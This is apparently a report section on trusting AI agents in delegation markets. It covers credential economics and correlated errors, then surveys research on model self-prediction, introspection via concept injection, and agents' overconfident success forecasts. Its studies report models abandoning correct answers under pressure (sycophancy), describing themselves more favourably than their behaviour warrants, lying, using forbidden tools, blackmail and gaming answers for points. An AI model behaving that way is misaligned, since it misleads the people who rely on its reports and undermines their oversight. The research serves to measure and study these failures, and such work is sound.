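A reliable provider earns *B*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub> with the credential and *B*<sub>L</sub> without it, so it wants the credential only if *c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g*. A separating equilibrium exists when both conditions hold. If the credential costs a reliable provider nothing, the first condition becomes *c* > *g*, which means that sustaining a false claim must cost more than the claim brings in.

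With only Provider A and Clause Digest in the market, *g* is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 per task. If the credential costs Provider A 0.05 per task, faking it must cost Clause Digest more than 0.30 extra. The theorem leaves out a limit set by Provider A's own costs. Provider A makes at most 0.15 per task, so it would leave the market if the credential cost more than that, even though 0.15 is far below *g*.

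The cost of faking a credential must be compared with the total gain from all the tasks it is used for. If Clause Digest can fake a credential once and use it for 100 tasks, it gains 35, so a test that costs 1 to cheat on will not deter it. Expiry dates help by limiting how many tasks an agent can win with each faked credential.

Mittal counts lost reputation as part of *c*. If callers detect a false claim with probability *p* in each period, and a provider values the next period at δ times the present one, the expected loss is roughly δ*pg*/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, this loss exceeds *g* when *p* is above about 11%.

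The formula overstates the deterrent for a provider that can't do good work. It counts the higher price as a loss, but Clause Digest could never have earned that price honestly. If callers who catch it merely start paying it 0.60, it is no worse off than if it had been honest, and it keeps what it has already gained. To deter it, callers would have to punish it further, for instance by refusing it all future work. It would then lose an honest profit of 0.30 per task, and with δ at 0.9, honesty would be more profitable if callers caught it on more than about 13% of tasks. The formula better suits a provider that can do good work but is tempted to cut corners, because that provider could earn the higher price honestly and would lose it if caught.

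The theorem also assumes that providers know how reliable they are. No penalty will deter a provider that believes its own false claim, so for honest mistakes the accuracy of the test matters more than the size of the penalty. A later section describes measurements of such overconfidence.

### Chains and second opinions

A provider may delegate part of its task to another agent, which may do the same. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If each step includes a check that catches and corrects half the errors, reliability per step rises to 92.5% and the chain's to about 79%.

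The 61% figure assumes that the agents' errors are independent. The chain is right only 55% of the time if the agents never fail on the same contract, because their failures then add up to 45%, and 85% of the time if they always fail on the same contracts. A chain is therefore more reliable than 61% when errors tend to fall on the same contracts. Later agents may also repair earlier mistakes, which is why *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the corresponding formula for agents under attack as only a rough upper bound on failure.

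Even so, errors do build up in practice. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even the frontier models of the time corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were infrequent but severe, and accumulated without warning.

Correlated errors make second opinions less useful to a caller. A majority vote of three agents that err independently, each right 85% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time. If all three fail on the same tasks, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

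Real models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. A model used as a judge has the same weakness, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

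A vote can still help a caller that does not know which provider is best. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models extract hazard warnings from official pages about chemicals. On substances with several warnings, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in one of 70. A caller choosing a model at random would have done much worse, though the whole test covered only nine substances. Tunctürk and colleagues add that copies of the last agent in a chain cannot correct an error they all receive from an earlier agent.

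### Testing the argument

Mittal simulates the market but reports no measurements of a live system. The simulated market collapses without the remedies and recovers once *c* exceeds *g*. The simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose every provider's reliability, so it illustrates the theorems but provides no evidence about real markets.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, come closer to a test. In each of their markets, four experts offered to solve problems for four customers, with GPT-5.1 playing every role. Only the experts knew whether a problem was big or small, and a cheap treatment solved only small ones. When the agents met once and no rules applied, customers hired nobody unless the experimenters had told the experts to maximise the two sides' joint earnings. When experts were liable for solving the problem,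 every customer entered the market.

Reputation was less dependable. Over 16 rounds, most customers entered the market as prices fell, but experts without instructions to be fair or generous still cheated most of the time. When experts were instructed to maximise their own earnings, customers who could recognise experts from earlier rounds earned a total of $55 per market, compared with $160 for customers who could not and about $102 for staying out. When experts had no stated goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub found that customers paid attention to low prices and overlooked the experts' incentive to cheat. The experiment used only one model. Customers also saw only their own history, so a public record might work better. The experiment concerns experts that choose to cheat, whereas Clause Digest cannot do any better.

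Reputation also works only if agents keep the same identity. Callers cannot punish Clause Digest by refusing it work if it can register under a new name the next day. Requiring a deposit, for example, would make new identities expensive, but it would also keep out honest newcomers. A later section examines a working reputation system with this problem.

Finally, attesters can misreport in favour of those who pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Researchers then tried a different arrangement at 233 of 473 plants. According to 3ie's account of the trial, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from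 a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully.

Mittal's public log would make such rechecks easier, and attesters could also post a deposit that they lose if a recheck shows their attestation was false. But a log cannot show that an attester chose easy tests, and the proposal still lets providers choose and pay their attesters. The Gujarat trial suggests changing that arrangement too, although it tested several reforms together, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

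### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rely more on checking the result than on judging the provider. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", a caller delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the caller keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked. They also propose adding a field to A2A tasks that specifies, before work starts, what evidence the provider must supply, such as a log of software tests. A provider that could not supply it would have to decline the task.

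Reliable checks would solve the lemons problem in the example, because callers could pay only for correct summaries. At 0.92 per correct summary, Provider A would earn 0.87 per task on average, Provider B 0.74 and Clause Digest 0.55. All three would cover their costs, and callers would not need to know each provider's reliability. But callers would keep only about 0.06 per task on average, so checking would have to cost less than that.

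Splitting a task does not always make it easy to check. Software can confirm that every sentence the provider quotes is in the contract, but deciding who owes what when one clause limits another takes legal judgement. The combined result can also be wrong, even when each part is correct, if the provider misses a clause. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as open-ended research need highly trusted providers or expensive oversight.

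Some of the proposed checks are also weak against answers that are confident but wrong. A cryptographic proof can show that Clause Digest ran a particular program on the contract, but not that the program interpreted it correctly. Rewarding agents that give the majority answer would also reward a mistake that most of them share. In another scheme, the provider posts a deposit and the task counts as successful unless the caller objects in time, but a caller that hasn't noticed a mistake won't object. In a chain of agents, each one checks the next one's work and passes on a signed report, so a bad check early on can mislead everyone who relies on it.

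The rule suits work such as programming, where automated tests can check each result with little effort. Mittal's remedies suit work such as contract summaries, where a lawyer can prepare answers for a few old contracts but cannot review every new one. Neither approach helps much when nobody can check even a sample, and the caller must then rely mostly on what the provider says about itself.

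## Whether a model's account of its behaviour is about that model

Besides listing skills, a provider can describe how it tends to behave. The contract planner might ask Clause Digest how often it guesses when a clause is unclear, or whether it would drop a correct summary because a client objected. A provider can answer in seconds, even about situations nobody has tested. But language models learn from a lot of text about AI assistants, so the answer may describe assistants in general rather than the model giving it. Such an answer would not help the planner choose between two providers.

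*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests how much of a model's account of its behaviour is specific to that model. Its nine evaluations cover sycophancy, demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, choosing an answer believed to be wrong because it earns more points, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, breaking an airline's rules as its customer-service agent, handing the airline's customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The twelve model entries are six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones that were each run both with and without reasoning. For each entry, the paper compares fifteen ways to predict its behaviour.

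### Predicting sycophancy

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever it is right, a simulated user insists on a different option. The model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons.

Each prediction method estimates these rates, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates across subjects. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A method can therefore score well by identifying the subjects where the model gives in most, even if all its estimates are too low. A method that gives the same estimate for every subject scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar tuned the wording of their questions on 34 subjects, wrote down what they expected to find,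 and then scored the methods once on the other 23.

Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized model from Meta, predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections in any subject. When it was given the exact questions and objections, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its actual behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave in was a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.37.

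A model can therefore predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar asked each model the same questions about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked whether other models' answers about themselves fitted the model under test, and they gave its record to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, to analyse. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its first-person answers should predict its behaviour better than these controls do.

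It did not. The table gives average correlations with measured behaviour across the evaluations and models.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's own record in other situations, read by the model | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by the outside analyst | 0.28 |
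| Exact test items, model asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact items improved its predictions a great deal, but asking it about itself instead of asking a general question did not improve them further. The difference between the first-person and general questions was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. Even the better predictions were modest. The first-person predictions typically reached about 27% of the maximum score that measurement noise allows.

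The 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several answers, which tends to cancel out individual errors and raise the correlation. A fairer comparison matches one model's answers with one model's behaviour. In that comparison, answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The 0.53 shows how much behaviour the models share. Self-prediction should not be expected to match it, because no model saw the measurements behind it when answering.

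The analyst's lead over the model reading its own record, 0.28 against 0.19, may only mean that the analyst was a better reader. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. Predictions correlated at 0.24 when a model read its own record and at 0.25 when it read another's, so a record was about as useful to other models as to the model it described.

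Models gave much the same answers when asked repeatedly, so random variation does not explain the poor results. Reluctance to confess does not fully explain them either. In one test, a model had only to state how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, without admitting to any particular one, and the answers were still uninformative. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better, although the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a small improvement.

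### Flattering answers

Models did consistently make more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower after seeing the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The pattern is broad, but Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned.

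Part of the reason may be that a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and answer 0% when asked what it would do, but estimates a frequency when asked about agents in general. On 27% of the items that the smaller models answered both ways, the first-person answer was exactly zero and the general one was higher. The reverse happened on 3%. A more explicit question could make the denial stronger. One small Gemini model predicted from a vague description that it would choose the overvalued wrong answer 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero when the question stated that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

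A caller can't correct for this by adding 15 points to every answer, because the size of the error depends on the behaviour. The caller would need measurements to find it. When the models had only a description of that test, their first-person predictions were 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for agents in general were 31 points too high. For the use of forbidden tools, first-person predictions were 42 points too low.

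### Where a null result means more

If every model behaves alike in a given situation, a model has nothing specific to know about itself, and a failure to find self-knowledge is unsurprising. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise. If *r* were 0.45 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be 0.75. The share is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, since it may have stable quirks that it can't describe.

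The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was similarly low, at about 0.10, for choosing wrong answers for points. Failures of self-knowledge on these evaluations are almost inevitable, so they prove little.

For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 0.97, so self-knowledge could have helped a lot, but first-person predictions reached only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the exact items. The test had only seven scored situations, and the models saw how each one began but not the long conversation that followed. They may have failed because conversations are hard to forecast.

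The clearest negative result is for demographic bias. About three-quarters of the variation was specific to individual models, and each model saw everything that would determine its decision. Yet the correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour was 0.26 whether the question was about that model or about agents in general. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, the first-person answers still had a correlation of 0.15 with the model's own behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but since the general question did equally well, it more likely came from reading the items carefully.

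### Predicting a single answer

These results seem to conflict with earlier evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for such access by further training, or fine-tuning, two models on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. The researchers then asked about new prompts, with questions such as "Would your output be an odd or even number?" If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the two models should have done equally well, or the more capable one should have done better.

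Binder and colleagues found that a model usually predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o, a more capable model, by 17 percentage points. In a second experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions about itself shifted to match its new behaviour.

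The ability was narrow. Before training, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%, and models still struggled with longer outputs such as stories. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may start to work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about. That would count as privileged access, but it would be of little use to a caller, because the planner can find out what Clause Digest would answer about a clause by sending it the clause.

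A caller can't as easily find out how a provider behaves across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether Binder's kind of training also teaches models to report this. The training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The three other models they trained showed a similar pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the computation that produces an answer already contains the features of that answer, while no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

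Training models directly on records of their own rates raised Gemma 4 31B's correlation from 0.76 to 0.95 on new categories of the kind of question used in training, but brought no broad improvement on the nine evaluations. Training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe, by about 5 percentage points for Gemma and 27 for Llama. A provider trained once on its record may therefore describe the model as it was before that training.

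A penalty during training may remedy that problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about itself and penalised it for departing from the original model's behaviour. Its ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions about itself did not improve. The penalty therefore keeps a self-description from becoming outdated without making it more accurate.

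### The case against privileged access

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan proposed that a model introspects whenever it accurately reports an internal state and the report is causally linked to that state. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence and then inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would count reading a thermometer as introspection. A person who sees a thermometer reading and correctly reports a fever has learned nothing that a visitor couldn't learn the same way. For a process to count as introspection, they require it to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement suits a caller, which has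 no reason to ask a provider for something it could find out as easily from the provider's output.

By this standard, Song and colleagues found no introspection in four models. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. However, this is a weak test of introspection in general. Temperature acts on a model's output probabilities after the network has computed them, so the network may have no internal trace of it to report.

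*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) avoids that difficulty by testing something the models do contain, their knowledge of language. It compared 21 open models with near-identical ones and found no sign that models had special access to their own knowledge. This is a demanding control, because a model could outperform a very different one just by being more similar to itself, without any special access.

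Karvonen and colleagues brought the question closer to ordinary use with software that searches real conversations for odd behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short program called `randomNum` would return. After the investigators renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. Each experiment therefore gives a known answer to the question of whether a particular edit would have changed the model's behaviour.

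Untrained models answered such questions badly. In a related test, the researchers put the user's opinion in the prompt and asked models whether removing it would have changed their answer. Qwen3-8B always answered yes, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. Training helped a lot. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data, with about 24,000 examples for each target model, neither predicted itself better than the other did. On held-out investigations, the trained Qwen models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target model and only read the conversation.

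The evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access with the same pair of models, in a narrower test with hints planted in the prompt. Binder's group had found none in that kind of test with a different pair. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general tendencies from examples before any inside information can add to them. If the second explanation is right, more varied tasks would need more training.

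### Detecting an injected concept

Other research alters a model's internal state and tests whether the model notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a Claude model's activations (internal numerical values) as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control text. Adding the difference to the model's activations during another conversation injects the concept of capitals without mentioning it in the prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

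When Lindsey injected a concept into the internal state of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models detected and named it about 20% of the time, provided the injection was at the right place and strength. They reported the concept before it had affected their output, so they could not have inferred it by reading what they had written. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply. The model later called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread beforehand. The model's account therefore depended on its internal state, but an outsider could make the account false by manipulating that state.

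Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, not a result of the model reading its own output, and the report must draw on an internal representation of the state. The experiments do not directly show that this last requirement is met, and Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model might only be noticing that something is unusual. They repeated the experiment on open models and added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often tell normal trials from injected ones, but they also reported injections when only the prompt was unusual. When the models could choose "manipulated prompt" as an answer, Llama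 performed near chance, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

They add that privileged access would not be enough to prove introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value exceeded a threshold. The report would be accurate and based on information no outsider had, but nothing in the rule would represent the model's own thoughts. This distinction matters more for theories of mind than for delegation, since a caller could use an accurate report however it was produced.

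*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the best evidence that such an alarm exists. In Gemma 3 27B, many small features respond to an injected concept and suppress a set of "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer no. When the researchers reset the gates to their values in an ordinary conversation, the model's default "no" returned and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

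The model raised no false alarms in the standard version of the test. Suppressing its trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% but also caused false alarms in 7.3% of normal trials. Ordinary training may therefore hide some of the ability. The gates respond to many kinds of disturbance, and naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the network. These results fit Singh's view that the models detect irregularities, but count against the simpler explanation that an injection just makes a model more likely to answer yes.

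### Reporting learned priorities

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can describe something about their conduct. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options, such as two flats or two refrigerators. They gave each character random weights, from −100 to +100, for five attributes, so one character might value high ceilings and dislike natural light. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights.

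After learning to choose as the characters would, the models reported in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the reports of the untrained models correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues also found that this training improved reports about preferences the models already had.

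These correlations are far higher than Blandfort and Pawar's 0.04, but the tasks differ. Plunkett's models reported a few fixed priorities that they had just learned from consistent examples, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour that emerge across varied situations. Plunkett and colleagues also did not check whether each model's reports fitted its own choices better than the other model's, although both had trained on the same examples. Their results show that a model can describe what it has learned from examples, but not that it has privileged access.

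### Which self-reports a caller could use

A provider's prediction of its own conduct is a poor basis for choosing it. If Clause Digest says it would never guess at an unclear clause, the planner has learned roughly what any assistant would say, with a bias in its own favour. Asking how AI agents in general would behave, with the actual clauses attached, gives an equally good forecast with less bias. Measurements of similar models are better still where they exist. Asking which of two situations is more likely to cause a lapse also worked better than asking for a rate. When models saw only descriptions, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.04 respectively.

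A model's reports of its own priorities are more promising, particularly if the operator has trained it to give them. Clause Digest might report that it puts brevity ahead of completeness, and the planner could check this on a couple of old contracts. Such a report would help prevent misunderstandings about the kind of summary the planner wants.

Detecting an internal disturbance is a separate ability, and a caller should give an alarm more weight than the absence of one. Suppose one job in ten involves a disturbance, and the provider detects 20% of disturbances and raises false alarms on 1% of normal jobs. An alarm would raise the probability of a disturbance from 10% to about 69%, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 8%. The caller might not care whether the cause was altered activations or a strange instruction hidden in the contract, since either would be a reason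 to check the work. But these experiments told models what to look for, and none tested an alarm during delegated work. A provider can also confuse the two parties to a contract when there is no disturbance.

If Clause Digest has a record of its past behaviour, it can use that record to describe itself more accurately. The planner should still ask for the record and read it, or have another model read it, because the provider has not shown that it can interpret the record any better and has a reason to present it favourably.

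## Asking agents to forecast their own success

A caller can also ask a provider how likely it is to succeed at a specific task. Because the forecast concerns one task, the caller can later compare it with the outcome. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models estimate the "probability that I know" the answer to a question, and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Success at an agent's task is harder to forecast than success at a factual question, because the agent may edit files, run commands and change its approach many times before it finishes.

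An agent's forecast before it starts a task helps the caller decide whether to hand the task over, and a forecast after the work helps the caller decide whether to accept the result or have it checked.

### Forecasts before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt told each model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. Each model then attempted the tasks in separate sessions.

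Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling the two kinds of task apart, although most still scored lower on this ability, measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers had to switch reasoning off, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. Models that can reason first may forecast better than these did.

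### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. For each contract, the model gave a forecast and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and the researchers instructed it in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

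Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each model faced all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts were within its ability. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

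GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. From the start, it had some ability to identify risky tasks, but a model gains nothing from that ability if it accepts nearly every contract. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. After eight contracts, however, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

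A model could lose money through bad forecasts or bad decisions. A model that is indifferent to risk should accept any contract when its forecast of success is above 50%. At a forecast of 80%, its expected earnings are 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60. If its true chance of success is only 50%, it will earn nothing on average, even though its decision followed correctly from its forecast.

To test whether the models decided in this way, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far. In each group, they found the forecast threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, so the models were acting consistently on forecasts that were too high.

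The thresholds also show how the models valued risk. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if *u*(*w*) is the value a model places on a total profit of *w* dollars,

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

A threshold of 60%, for example, would mean that losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse, so a fairly small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts made it decline many more contracts.

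The evidence that the models decided rationally is their consistent thresholds. Barkan and colleagues also cite the fact that every model preferred more profit to less, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. Each model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the forecast. The experiment also doesn't require privileged access, because all the models had solved or failed the same tasks and could have ranked them by general difficulty.

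### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent forecasts its success better once it has read the code and tried a solution. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in real software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and they gave a forecast after each call and another after submitting.

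All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The final forecast was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first, but they then slowly grew confident on tasks they would fail, which erased the gain. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

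In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. A second agent made the forecasts, using the same model as the agent that did the work. Before the work it could read the code but not run it, and afterwards it could also read the proposed change. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for AUROC where reported.

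| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
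| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The results show no sign that seeing the finished work helped the forecaster tell successes from failures. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, but the intervals are about 25 points wide and overlap heavily, so this doesn't establish that early forecasts are better.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution distracts the forecaster from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know an exact internal name that it had no way to look up. The forecaster raised this to 82% after reading the agent's change, which looked tidy but failed.

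They then told the forecaster to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the change was correct. In one case this lowered a forecast from 85% to 25%, because the forecaster found that later code would drop the field the change had added. Forecasts fell for all three models. GPT's fell by 11 points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so the new prompt made its forecasts lower without making them much better at separating the two. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Larger falls on failures are what we would expect if the search was finding real faults, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

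Drops in confidence during the work were no more useful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. But forecasts fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed, so a caller that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have ended runs that were going to succeed. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which studied long research tasks, also concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure.

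Asking more models did not help either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work on whether a change would succeed or fail, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models are much more capable, but most of them are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent could test its work on visible cases, but its score, from 0 to 100, depended on hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the score.

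All fourteen agents overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. Their predicted ranges should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but did so in only 55% of runs. They went wrong mainly by expecting their work to do almost as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. They predicted a drop of 5.5 points, but the actual drop was about 18. In one task, a Gemini 4 model rebuilt two example machine parts perfectly from drawings, but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar, unseen parts.

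Extra checking didn't solve this, because agents checked their work against the same familiar cases. In about half the runs, the agent named the risk that its work would not generalise, but its forecast was as inflated as those in the other runs. The contract planner could have the same problem if it sent Clause Digest a few sample leases along with the job. Good results on those leases would make both agents too confident about the next lease.

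The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Cole and colleagues had eight attempts by each model at each task. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one, compared with 50% for choosing by the score on the familiar cases.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a still larger bias in forecasts made before the work. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, so it should have solved about 54, but it solved nine (10.3%). Solving nine open research problems is impressive, but the forecasts were far too high, and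 a forecast of 50% for every problem would have been more accurate. The forecasts were still better than chance at distinguishing the problems the model solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71 (chance is 0.5).

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two much smaller ones on command-line tasks and found that the small models were more overconfident. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A caller comparing the two forecasts would have had no reason to prefer GLM-5.2.

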